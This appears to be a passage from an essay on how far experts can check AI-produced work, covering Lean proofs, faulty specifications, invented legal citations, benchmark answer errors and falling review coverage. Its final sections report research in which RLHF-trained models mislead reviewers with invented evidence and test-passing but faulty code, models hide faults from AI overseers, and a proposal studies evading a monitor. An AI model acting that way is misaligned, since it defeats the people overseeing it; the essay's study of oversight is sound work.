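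Some of the Lean code also proves less than the paper does. In November, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A company that counted every paper with "some Lean code" as verified would report about 45%, which is too high.

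OpenAI says it has fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. These claims also need checking, and it again takes a specialist to tell whether a theorem settles the original question or only an easier one.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers that an expert has read in full, so the reviewed share is unknown. Corrections only roughly indicate how much has been read. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs by 10 October. These 17 are about 2% of the papers. The true error rate could be much higher, because four days is too short to read many papers of this kind. Leech and colleagues also point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

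None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which fits OpenAI's warning, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But this is weak evidence that the formalised results are safer, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code. Buzzard also attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error, so they may amount to a single mistake.

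A mistake can also spread from one paper to another. The 62-page paper on solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even an expert who checks every line of the paper will not know whether its conclusion is true until someone has also checked those two results.

Checking the whole release would take roughly 1,400 days of expert time. Assuming that each of the 216 problems without a complete Lean proof needs 60 pages of reading, at ten pages a day, those problems would take about 1,300 days, or five person-years. The other 156 would take 78 days, assuming that an expert needs half a day to compare a Lean statement with the original problem. A hundred specialists could do all of this in about 14 days each, so the volume alone doesn't make the release impossible to check. It would probably be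 harder to find a hundred people with the right knowledge for these problems and persuade them to put their own work aside.

More formal proofs would reduce the reading further, and AI can now write them quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished in 11 days a formalisation that people had expected to take years. But the volume of proofs could become hard to check even by computer. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one project already has more than 50 million lines, and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says that the current way of running independent checkers won't work for projects of that size, and that Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

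### Is a certificate enough?

The Lean and Mathlib communities say they have "full confidence" in the Riemann proof, although none of them claims to understand it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to stand because, as Torres summarises his argument, a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Some mathematicians already require a certificate before they announce a result. A September post on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) mentions one who held a result back because Lean had not yet verified it. The post also describes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

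Others want a proof that people can understand. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede regard proof as a matter of shared understanding, which a certificate alone doesn't supply. The mathematician Terence Tao ranks new results by how "digested" they are. He ranked a human-readable proof about fluid flow as the most digested of three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November, and the Lean-only Riemann proof as the least. Aaronson is confident in the certificate, but he agrees that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

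The case for accepting the certificate is very strong if the only question is whether the theorem is true. Human referees, unlike a kernel, get tired, skip steps and trust one another's reputations. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems, and they can't learn those from a certificate.

A Lean proof may not verify the paper it accompanies. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can therefore be sound while the written argument, which most mathematicians will read and build on, contains an error. Alpöge's release didn't have this problem because it had no written argument.

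Some machine-checked proofs take people much longer to understand than others. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method of solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation came with a Lean proof, so experts who might have spent months deciding whether to believe it could start simplifying it at once. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation,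 whose core algorithm a Claude model found without human input.

The Riemann proof has also become shorter, though it is still not easy to understand. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines. Six kernels accepted the shorter version. The figure of 100 person-years therefore reflects the unnecessary length of the first version more than the difficulty of the ideas.

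Rubinstein has also used several AI models to write a 265-page guide, still unfinished, in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves outright, and identifies which parts it takes from the Lean code. A mathematician can follow the outline of the argument but still has to rely on Lean's kernel for the rest.

Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians who work on formalisation take a position between the two camps. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Such damage could come from unchecked definitions, like the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem. If many later projects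 build on a library whose definitions nobody has read, a single wrong definition could change what thousands of certified theorems mean.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Programmers can use proof assistants too. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input.

Suppose a program sorts a list of payments by date, inserting them one at a time into their proper places in a new list. The specification requires the finished list to be in date order and to contain exactly the payments in the original. An empty list meets the specification. If the program handles every list of ten payments correctly and inserts an eleventh in the right place, it also handles every list of eleven. The same reasoning leads from eleven to twelve and so on, so one short proof covers lists of any length.

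Formally verifying real software used to take a huge amount of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Langley expects AI to remove much of this work, because once the specification is right, the form of the proof hardly matters as long as the proof exists. He notes that the form can still matter when people need to adapt a proof to a changed program, or when a proof is so complicated that it uses up the checker's memory.

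Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that examined the Riemann proof, and also proved it sound, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner, who works on Lean. Con-leche is an alternative kernel whose specification requires everything it accepts to have a model in set theory. This means that people can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as true claims about sets, so con-leche should never accept a proof of a false statement. The soundness proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche. The program checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and needs 69% as many machine instructions as the official kernel.

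Breitner's account shows that supervising Claude included judging which design was worth pursuing, which he could not have learned from the proof that con-leche is sound. He first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. He worked on it for several weeks before concluding that it would be too slow for practical use, though part of that work was useful later.

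The proof also has limits. It assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so in principle a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. It also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

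The specification guarantees that con-leche doesn't accept proofs of false statements, but it doesn't limit how many valid proofs con-leche rejects. A program that rejected every proof would also meet the specification. Running con-leche on Mathlib fills this gap in practice, since it accepts millions of lines that other kernels also accept.

### When the specification is wrong

A specification can be wrong even when the proof that a program meets it is correct. Suppose the payments company specifies that its program must never charge the same payment number twice. An AI writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Then a customer's screen freezes, the customer presses "pay" again, and the website issues a second payment number. The program charges the customer twice, which the specification allows because the payment numbers differ. The kernel correctly accepted the proof,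 but the engineer should have specified that the program must not charge twice for the same order.

The aircraft maintenance rule from the experiments on AI code reviewers presents the same problem. If the person who writes the specification misunderstands the rule, the proof will certify a dangerous program. An engineer who reads only "formally verified" might check that program less carefully than an unverified one.

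No reliable figure exists for how often people write faulty specifications for AI-written programs. Tests are partial specifications, and OpenAI's audit found flaws in SWE-bench Verified even after engineers had vetted its problems, which gives some reason for concern. Formal specifications are more precise than most tests, but they can still be wrong, and fewer people can read them.

People can test a specification before relying on it. They can write programs that are plainly wrong and see whether the specification rules them out. For example, a program that never charges anybody meets the rule against charging twice, so the engineer learns that the specification must also require the company to collect what it is owed. They can also try the specification on specific cases, such as the customer with the frozen screen, and ask someone who knows the business whether the permitted result is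 acceptable. These checks find only the mistakes that someone thinks to look for, a limit they share with the planted errors that researchers use to test reviewers.

Formal verification therefore raises the verifiable share most when the specification is much easier to check than the work itself. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person can check a few lines of Lean instead of 17 million. But specifications for ordinary software can be nearly as long as the programs they describe. The rule for sorting payments takes one sentence, while a specification for calculating sales tax has to state the rates, exemptions and deadlines everywhere the company sells, and the engineer has to check it again whenever one of them changes.

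## How much can experts check in science and law?

Scientists and lawyers mostly have to check work by reading it, because no proof assistant can establish whether a drug works or whether a court should dismiss a claim. How much they can verify by reading depends on the claim. They can confirm in a minute that a cited paper exists or that a court decided a cited case. But a claim about a new drug's effect on patients may depend on a trial that nobody has run, and two good judges can disagree about what the same contract requires.

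### The layers of a claim

Suppose an AI system writes a paper reporting that a compound slows the growth of tumours in mice by blocking an enzyme. Another writes a legal brief asking a court to dismiss a customer's claim against the payments company because the customer complained too late. A reviewer can check four layers of each document, and some layers take much longer to check than others. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

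| | Scientific paper, 44 references | Legal brief, 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** are the sources real? | 1 minute each, 44 minutes in all | 1 minute each, 20 minutes in all |
| **Support:** do they back up the claims? | 15 minutes each, 11 hours in all | 20 minutes each, nearly 7 hours in all |
| **Inference:** does the argument follow? | 16 hours to reanalyse the data and look for other explanations | 8 hours to compare the facts and look for contrary decisions |
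| **Conclusion:** is it right? | Months to repeat the experiment | Months or years until a final ruling |

Checking everything except the conclusion takes about 28 hours for the paper and about 15 for the brief. Confirming that the sources exist takes less than 3% of that time in both cases.

Reviewers of human work don't usually check the conclusion either. A journal referee rarely repeats the experiment, and a law firm partner often signs a brief whose argument the court later rejects. Whether this matters depends on the request. A partner can verify that the AI has written the best honest case for dismissal, if that is what the company wanted. But if the company wanted to know whether the customer's claim will fail, the partner can only give an opinion, because the court decides.

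Quick checks give only weak evidence about what slower checks would find. A correct statement of the law may come with an invented citation, and a paper with accurate references may report a chance result. An accurate reference list used to be slightly stronger evidence, because someone who typed it by hand had probably opened at least some of the papers. An AI tool that looks up every reference before adding it can produce an accurate list for a paper that nobody has read.

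### Invented citations

Computers can check whether the sources cited in millions of papers exist. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research collections. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after AI writing tools came into wide use. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. They are spread across many papers but are more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording suggests AI help, and in the work of small or early-career teams.

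Anyone could have caught these references with a search, but the moderators who screen papers before they go online and the journals that publish them caught only a fraction. The verifiable share of references must therefore be close to 100%, while the reviewed share is clearly much lower. This doesn't show how well peer reviewers judge the science in AI-written papers, because a reviewer may examine the statistics closely and never look up a reference.

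The best-known count in law is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that an AI made up, most often citations. It had 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

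The total has more than tripled in eleven months, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Some of it may also come from delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin has presumably been adding older cases as he learns of them, so the counts for recent quarters may rise too.

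These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count of bad filings is also incomplete. With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations. If neither the judge nor the other side looks up a citation, or if the parties settle first, the case never appears. A brief with one invented citation and a brief with thirty can each add one case.

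If courts get better at catching invented citations, the number of recorded cases could rise while the problem becomes less common. Suppose litigants file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs this year and 2% contain an invented citation. If courts notice and describe 10% of those in their rulings, the database gains 200 cases. Suppose that next year only 1% of another 100,000 briefs contain one, but courts notice and describe 40% of them. The database then gains 400 cases, even though the rate of invented citations has halved.

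The geographic spread of the cases is just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that 1,116 of the 1,600 cases then in the database were from the United States, and that the list is crowd-sourced. American lawyers may make more of these errors, but Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

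Charlotin told Robert that he considers the number of cases fairly low and doesn't regard hallucinations as a serious problem. Matthew Lee, a barrister who collects British cases, disagrees. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he says he expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now but "was proved wrong". Neither collection is enough to settle the disagreement, because a few thousand cases is a small number compared with the documents that courts receive, but it is only a minimum.

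The British collection also suggests that many of these filings never had a qualified reviewer. Lee provisionally classifies 64 of his 100 entries as coming from people or companies without a lawyer, or from lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 involve lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the entries include suspected and disputed cases and that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. Given this mix, the collection is a poor guide to what lawyers catch when they check AI work.

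### Real sources, wrong claims

Invented cases are the easiest legal hallucinations to catch because verification tools can look for them, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. The errors that remain are often in what the brief says about real cases. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

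A brief in Arizona cited cases that did not exist and misused real ones. The judge found that 12 of its 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to Cronkite News (2025), which identifies three that did not exist. If those were the only invented ones, software that checks only whether a case exists would have caught three of the 12 bad citations and missed the other nine. More than half of the 16 citations that passed would then have been bad.

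Correcting a visible error can leave a more serious one in place. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist, although the cases were real. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The lawyer already knew of the risk as chair of the firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. The lawyer had to pay $2,500.

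Finding such errors requires reading the cases. *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations* (Folsom) quotes an order from a court that had read the sources cited in both a lawyer's filing and the list of corrections that followed. Several cases did not support the statements they were cited for, some quotations did not appear in the sources, and others had the wrong page references. The other side had already raised these objections, so at least two sets of readers had done checks that the lawyer should have done before filing.

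The work of checking often shifts to someone else in this way. New York judge Linda Kevins complained in January 2026 that such blunders waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. Based on the times in the table, a lawyer who checks only that the citations exist spends 20 minutes and leaves nearly seven hours of reading to the other side, which the judge may have to repeat.

Court rules can require more than a search for the case name. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule covers at least part of the support layer, depending on what a court takes "accurately" to mean. For example, a word-for-word quotation can still mislead if the judgment retracts the point in the next sentence.

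Searching real documents before answering helps AI tools avoid inventing cases, but they can still answer incorrectly. *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools that search this way hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This is a rate, unlike Charlotin's count, because the researchers chose the questions and knew how many answers there were.

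A brief may rely on many such answers. If it uses ten, and each independently has a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, there is an 84% chance that at least one does. At 33%, the chance is 98%. These tools have probably improved since the study, and errors may cluster when the questions are related. Still, the tools would have to improve a great deal before a lawyer could safely skip the reading. A 90% chance that all ten answers are free of hallucinations would require a rate of about 1% per answer.

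The 17% to 33% range measures the tools, not how many errors a lawyer would catch. To measure that, a firm would have to give its lawyers briefs with known errors at each layer, and it should report the detection rate for each layer separately. Suppose a test contains 60 invented cases, 30 real cases that don't support the claim, and 10 faulty arguments. Lawyers who catch every invented case, half of the unsupported claims and two of the faulty arguments have an overall detection rate of 77%. If the firm's software then removes all the invented cases before the lawyers see the briefs, their rate falls to 17 out of 40, or 43%, because the easy errors are gone, even though the lawyers are no worse at catching the rest.

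### Short answers that take a long time to check

Even when the sources are sound, a reviewer still has to decide whether the answer follows from them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI systems, is a well-documented example of what happens when experts have little time to do this. Experts in each field wrote the questions, with short answers and longer explanations, and other experts reviewed them. Although people wrote the answers, reviewers faced the same problem they face with AI answers at the edge of their knowledge.

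In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did not expect reviewers to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. This is understandable, because about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, according to the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Reviewing them all would take about 1,080 hours at five minutes each, while at an hour each it would take one person six and a half years of full-time work.

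In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own system and asked biologists and chemists to investigate. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that they found peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

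The exam's organisers then reported their own checks in a revised paper. According to the passage quoted in the post, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused group of questions, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Phan and colleagues put the expert disagreement rate for the exam more generally at 15.4%. They had also asked the public to report errors and carried out two audits of 300 questions each.

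None of these figures is strictly an error rate, because the expert who objects may be wrong. According to one comment under the post, for example, nobody has ever found a snakefly, a kind of predatory insect, in New Zealand. Another comment cites the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, which apparently records that snakeflies were introduced there about a century ago but did not become established. A reviewer with five minutes probably would not have found even the first objection.

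The way the organisers selected questions probably made matters worse. They kept a question only if leading AI models failed to give the author's answer. If the author's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would appear to have failed, and the question would go through. Of about 70,000 attempted submissions, 13,000 went to reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000, or 3,500, had a wrong answer and that the models never gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would have reached the reviewers, making up 27% of the questions they received.

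The same effect can arise whenever people look only at cases where an AI disagrees with an expert. As the AI improves, more of those disagreements will come from the expert's mistakes, and a reviewer who assumes the expert is right will record them as the AI's errors.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" questions are wrong or misleading*. A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team asked outside specialists to judge each question, answer and explanation, had several AI models attempt every question eight times, and left the final decision to its own experts. When a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the experts chose one or combined them.

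| Result of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers, since some repairs could be to the wording or the explanation. The models' scores give a rough idea of how many had a serious fault. After the repairs, scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones must have made up about a quarter of the total, which is close to what FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology. However, the reviewers had seen the models' answers, which may have drawn some of the corrections towards them.

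After a long review with specialists and AI help, experts could settle 1,811 of the exam's 2,500 questions, or 72%, which is the nearest thing to a verifiable share for hard scientific questions. Some of the other 28% needed a reference or expertise that the team didn't have, and the experts continued to disagree about others. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could reliably decide what was right. A team with more historians and linguists might have settled more. But every question in the exam is supposed to have a short, definite answer, unlike most research.

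### When experts disagree about what is worth doing

Some scientific work can't be checked against a known answer. A reviewer of a research proposal, for example, has to judge whether the result is likely to be worth the money and time before anyone knows what it will be. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models make this judgment for proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems.

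An AI model wrote the 135 proposals. One was to measure whether an AI can more easily get past the system monitoring it when it can observe that system's side effects, such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

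Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, agreement with researchers who had not taken part in that discussion rose to 68%. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

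Of the AI models that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, the best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer on 60% of the pairs, narrowly better than chance. The others did no better than chance. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers hid that question, the models' scores on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

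The researchers' rate of agreement limits how accurate they can be. When two people disagree about which of two proposals is better, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 23% of pairs, they make at least 23 mistakes between them for every 100 pairs, or 11.5 each on average. Their average accuracy therefore can't be above 88.5%, even if they are right whenever they agree. For the judgments before discussion, with 53% agreement, the limit is 76.5%.

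If a company required 90% detection and 10% false alarms, researchers would need to be 90% accurate. Researchers working in this way would fall just short even on the clearest 92 pairs, although the difference is well within the uncertainty of so small a test. They would fall far short on ordinary proposals, so few of these proposals would count towards the verifiable share by that standard.

True accuracy could be much lower than the limit, as it was for the experts in Dooskin's study of web pages. Nobody has carried out all the proposed research to see which of it is useful, so 77% measures only how often researchers agree.

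More time might raise the figure. A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. The paper's schedule supports this, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. The researchers' reasons for disagreeing suggest how far extra time could help. Baig and colleagues sorted those reasons as follows.

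| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a method will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different views of what matters, such as importance against novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its prompt | 5% |
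| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusion and ignorance of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements, and careful reading, clearer writing and a literature search could remove most of these. An experiment could in principle settle the 23% that come from different expectations, but running it would mean doing much of the proposed research. Checking cannot settle the 21% that come from different views of what matters, because two researchers who have read everything and expect the same result can still disagree about whether it is worth four months of work.

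The proposals in this last group weren't especially difficult to understand, and funding committees have the same arguments about proposals by people, so it would be misleading to say that AI has surpassed the experts here. An organisation can still decide who chooses and on what grounds, but that decision is a matter of policy, and calling it verification makes it sound more certain than it is.

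### Experiments that nobody has run

AI systems can suggest scientific hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even if the laboratory is testing more than ever. Suppose it used to come up with 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, so its backlog grew by 2 a month. With AI, it comes up with 20 and tests 10. It now tests a quarter more each month, but its backlog grows by 10 a month, and the share of hypotheses it tests has fallen from 80% to 50%.

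If AI speeds up the search for hypotheses more than it speeds up experiments, testing becomes the bottleneck. But a longer list of untested ideas isn't necessarily harmful. Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and if AI adds a hundred poor ones that a chemist can dismiss at a glance, the laboratory loses very little time.

If new hypotheses are plausible enough that only experiments can show which are right, the review budget has to cover laboratory time, materials and sometimes patients as well as expert hours. A cancer researcher might need 28 hours to check the sources and reasoning of a paper reporting that a compound slowed tumours in mice. An AI assistant might cut that time by finding the relevant passages, and a funder with many such papers could examine a sample, as lawyers do with large collections of documents. But repeating the experiment would still take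 months, because the tumours need that long to grow.

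## Does the share fall as models become more capable?

The arithmetic of the laboratory's backlog applies to any AI work that people have to check. The share that reviewers can cover is:

*reviewer hours ÷ (number of outputs × hours needed to check each one)*

up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose the payments company's AI agents produce 100 changes a month, and each takes an engineer 60 minutes to check. If the engineers have 100 hours a month for checking, they can check every change. If a better model raises output to 800 changes a month and everything else stays the same, they can check 12.5%. To check all 800, the company would need eight times as many reviewing hours, or the engineers would have to check each change in 7.5 minutes without missing more faults.

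Coverage can fall even while checking gets faster. If output doubles each year, checking time per output drops by 30% and reviewing hours grow by 10%, coverage falls by about a fifth each year, from 100% to just under 50% after three years.

The formula assumes that reviewers can check any output if they have enough time. If a fifth of the changes are beyond the engineers' knowledge, coverage can't exceed 80%, however many hours they have. The formula also assumes that reviewers' verdicts stay equally reliable as the models improve.

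### More output per reviewer

In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. For contributors with signs of AI use, the median increase was 202%. Regular contributors probably also do much of the reviewing, so each of them now has nearly three times as much code to read. A team that could once read everything would now get through about 35% of it if its hours and reading speed stayed the same. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the group includes only people who stayed active throughout, and they may have become more productive anyway.

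At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, so the formula predicts that the share of changes reviewed by a person would fall from 89% to 43%. It fell only to 68%, probably because reviewers spent less time on each change, as the growing number of silent approvals suggests. Comments per line also fell by more than half.

Both cases fit the view of Bodkin and colleagues that the volume of AI work will overwhelm oversight before its difficulty does. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Ordinary code is unlikely to have become incomprehensible so quickly. People more likely stopped reading it because there was too much of it or because reading it no longer seemed worth the time.

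### Longer and harder tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how demanding AI work has become. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

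At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If every output were ten times as long and took ten times as long to check, coverage would fall from 100% to 10% even if the number of outputs stayed the same. But checking time doesn't have to grow with task length. For example, a formal proof can get much longer while the statement people have to read stays the same. The horizon is also the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete about half the time, and companies may mostly give it shorter ones.

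In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. Extrapolating METR's data to September 2026 gives a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. If the internal figures are roughly right, reviewers' main problem is the volume of short outputs with frequent errors, since few tasks that take a person 12 minutes produce work that an expert can't understand.

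METR's measurements have also become less certain as models have improved. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test contains few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to guess how long these take people. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

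New long tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to complete one task.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's choice of tasks has had a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake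 in its model had cut the horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. We have even less reason to expect the difficulty of checking to rise steadily with task length.

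Most of METR's problems come from timing people. Judging the models' answers is easier, because the tasks have clear goals and a program can usually check the result, so a wide confidence interval doesn't show that experts can verify less than before. Tasks without an automatic score are more relevant. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were worse than the staff at this task, and the staff could recognise poor work. Lee expects judging to get harder on projects that take weeks or months, because people may disagree about whether such a project was done well.

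### Errors that persuade

A more capable model might also make mistakes that are harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. They gave reviewers 3 to 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages and each of its solutions to programming problems. The training made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. Some of the trained model's answers contained invented evidence. Some of its programs were harder to read and passed the reviewers' own tests but failed on other inputs.

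This training would not change the result of the coverage formula, because the reviewers had the same number of outputs and the same time for each. But they caught fewer of the errors. The models were small by today's standards and the reviewers had only minutes, so the result doesn't show how well an expert with a whole day would find errors in a 2026 model's work.

Later evidence is mixed. Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched a model's answers online had misplaced confidence, and OpenAI's AI reviewer had a lower detection rate on AI-written code. Both results suggest that the share falls. But in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked models to hide faults in programs and found that more capable models were no better at hiding them, only more likely to produce a fault that worked.

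### Contests between weaker and stronger models

Engels and colleagues had AI models oversee other AI models in four games, one of which involved hiding faults in code. In each game, the opponent tries to do something without the overseer stopping or exposing it. They wanted to find out how the overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the two models.

They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. An overseer's chance of winning is:

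*1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))*

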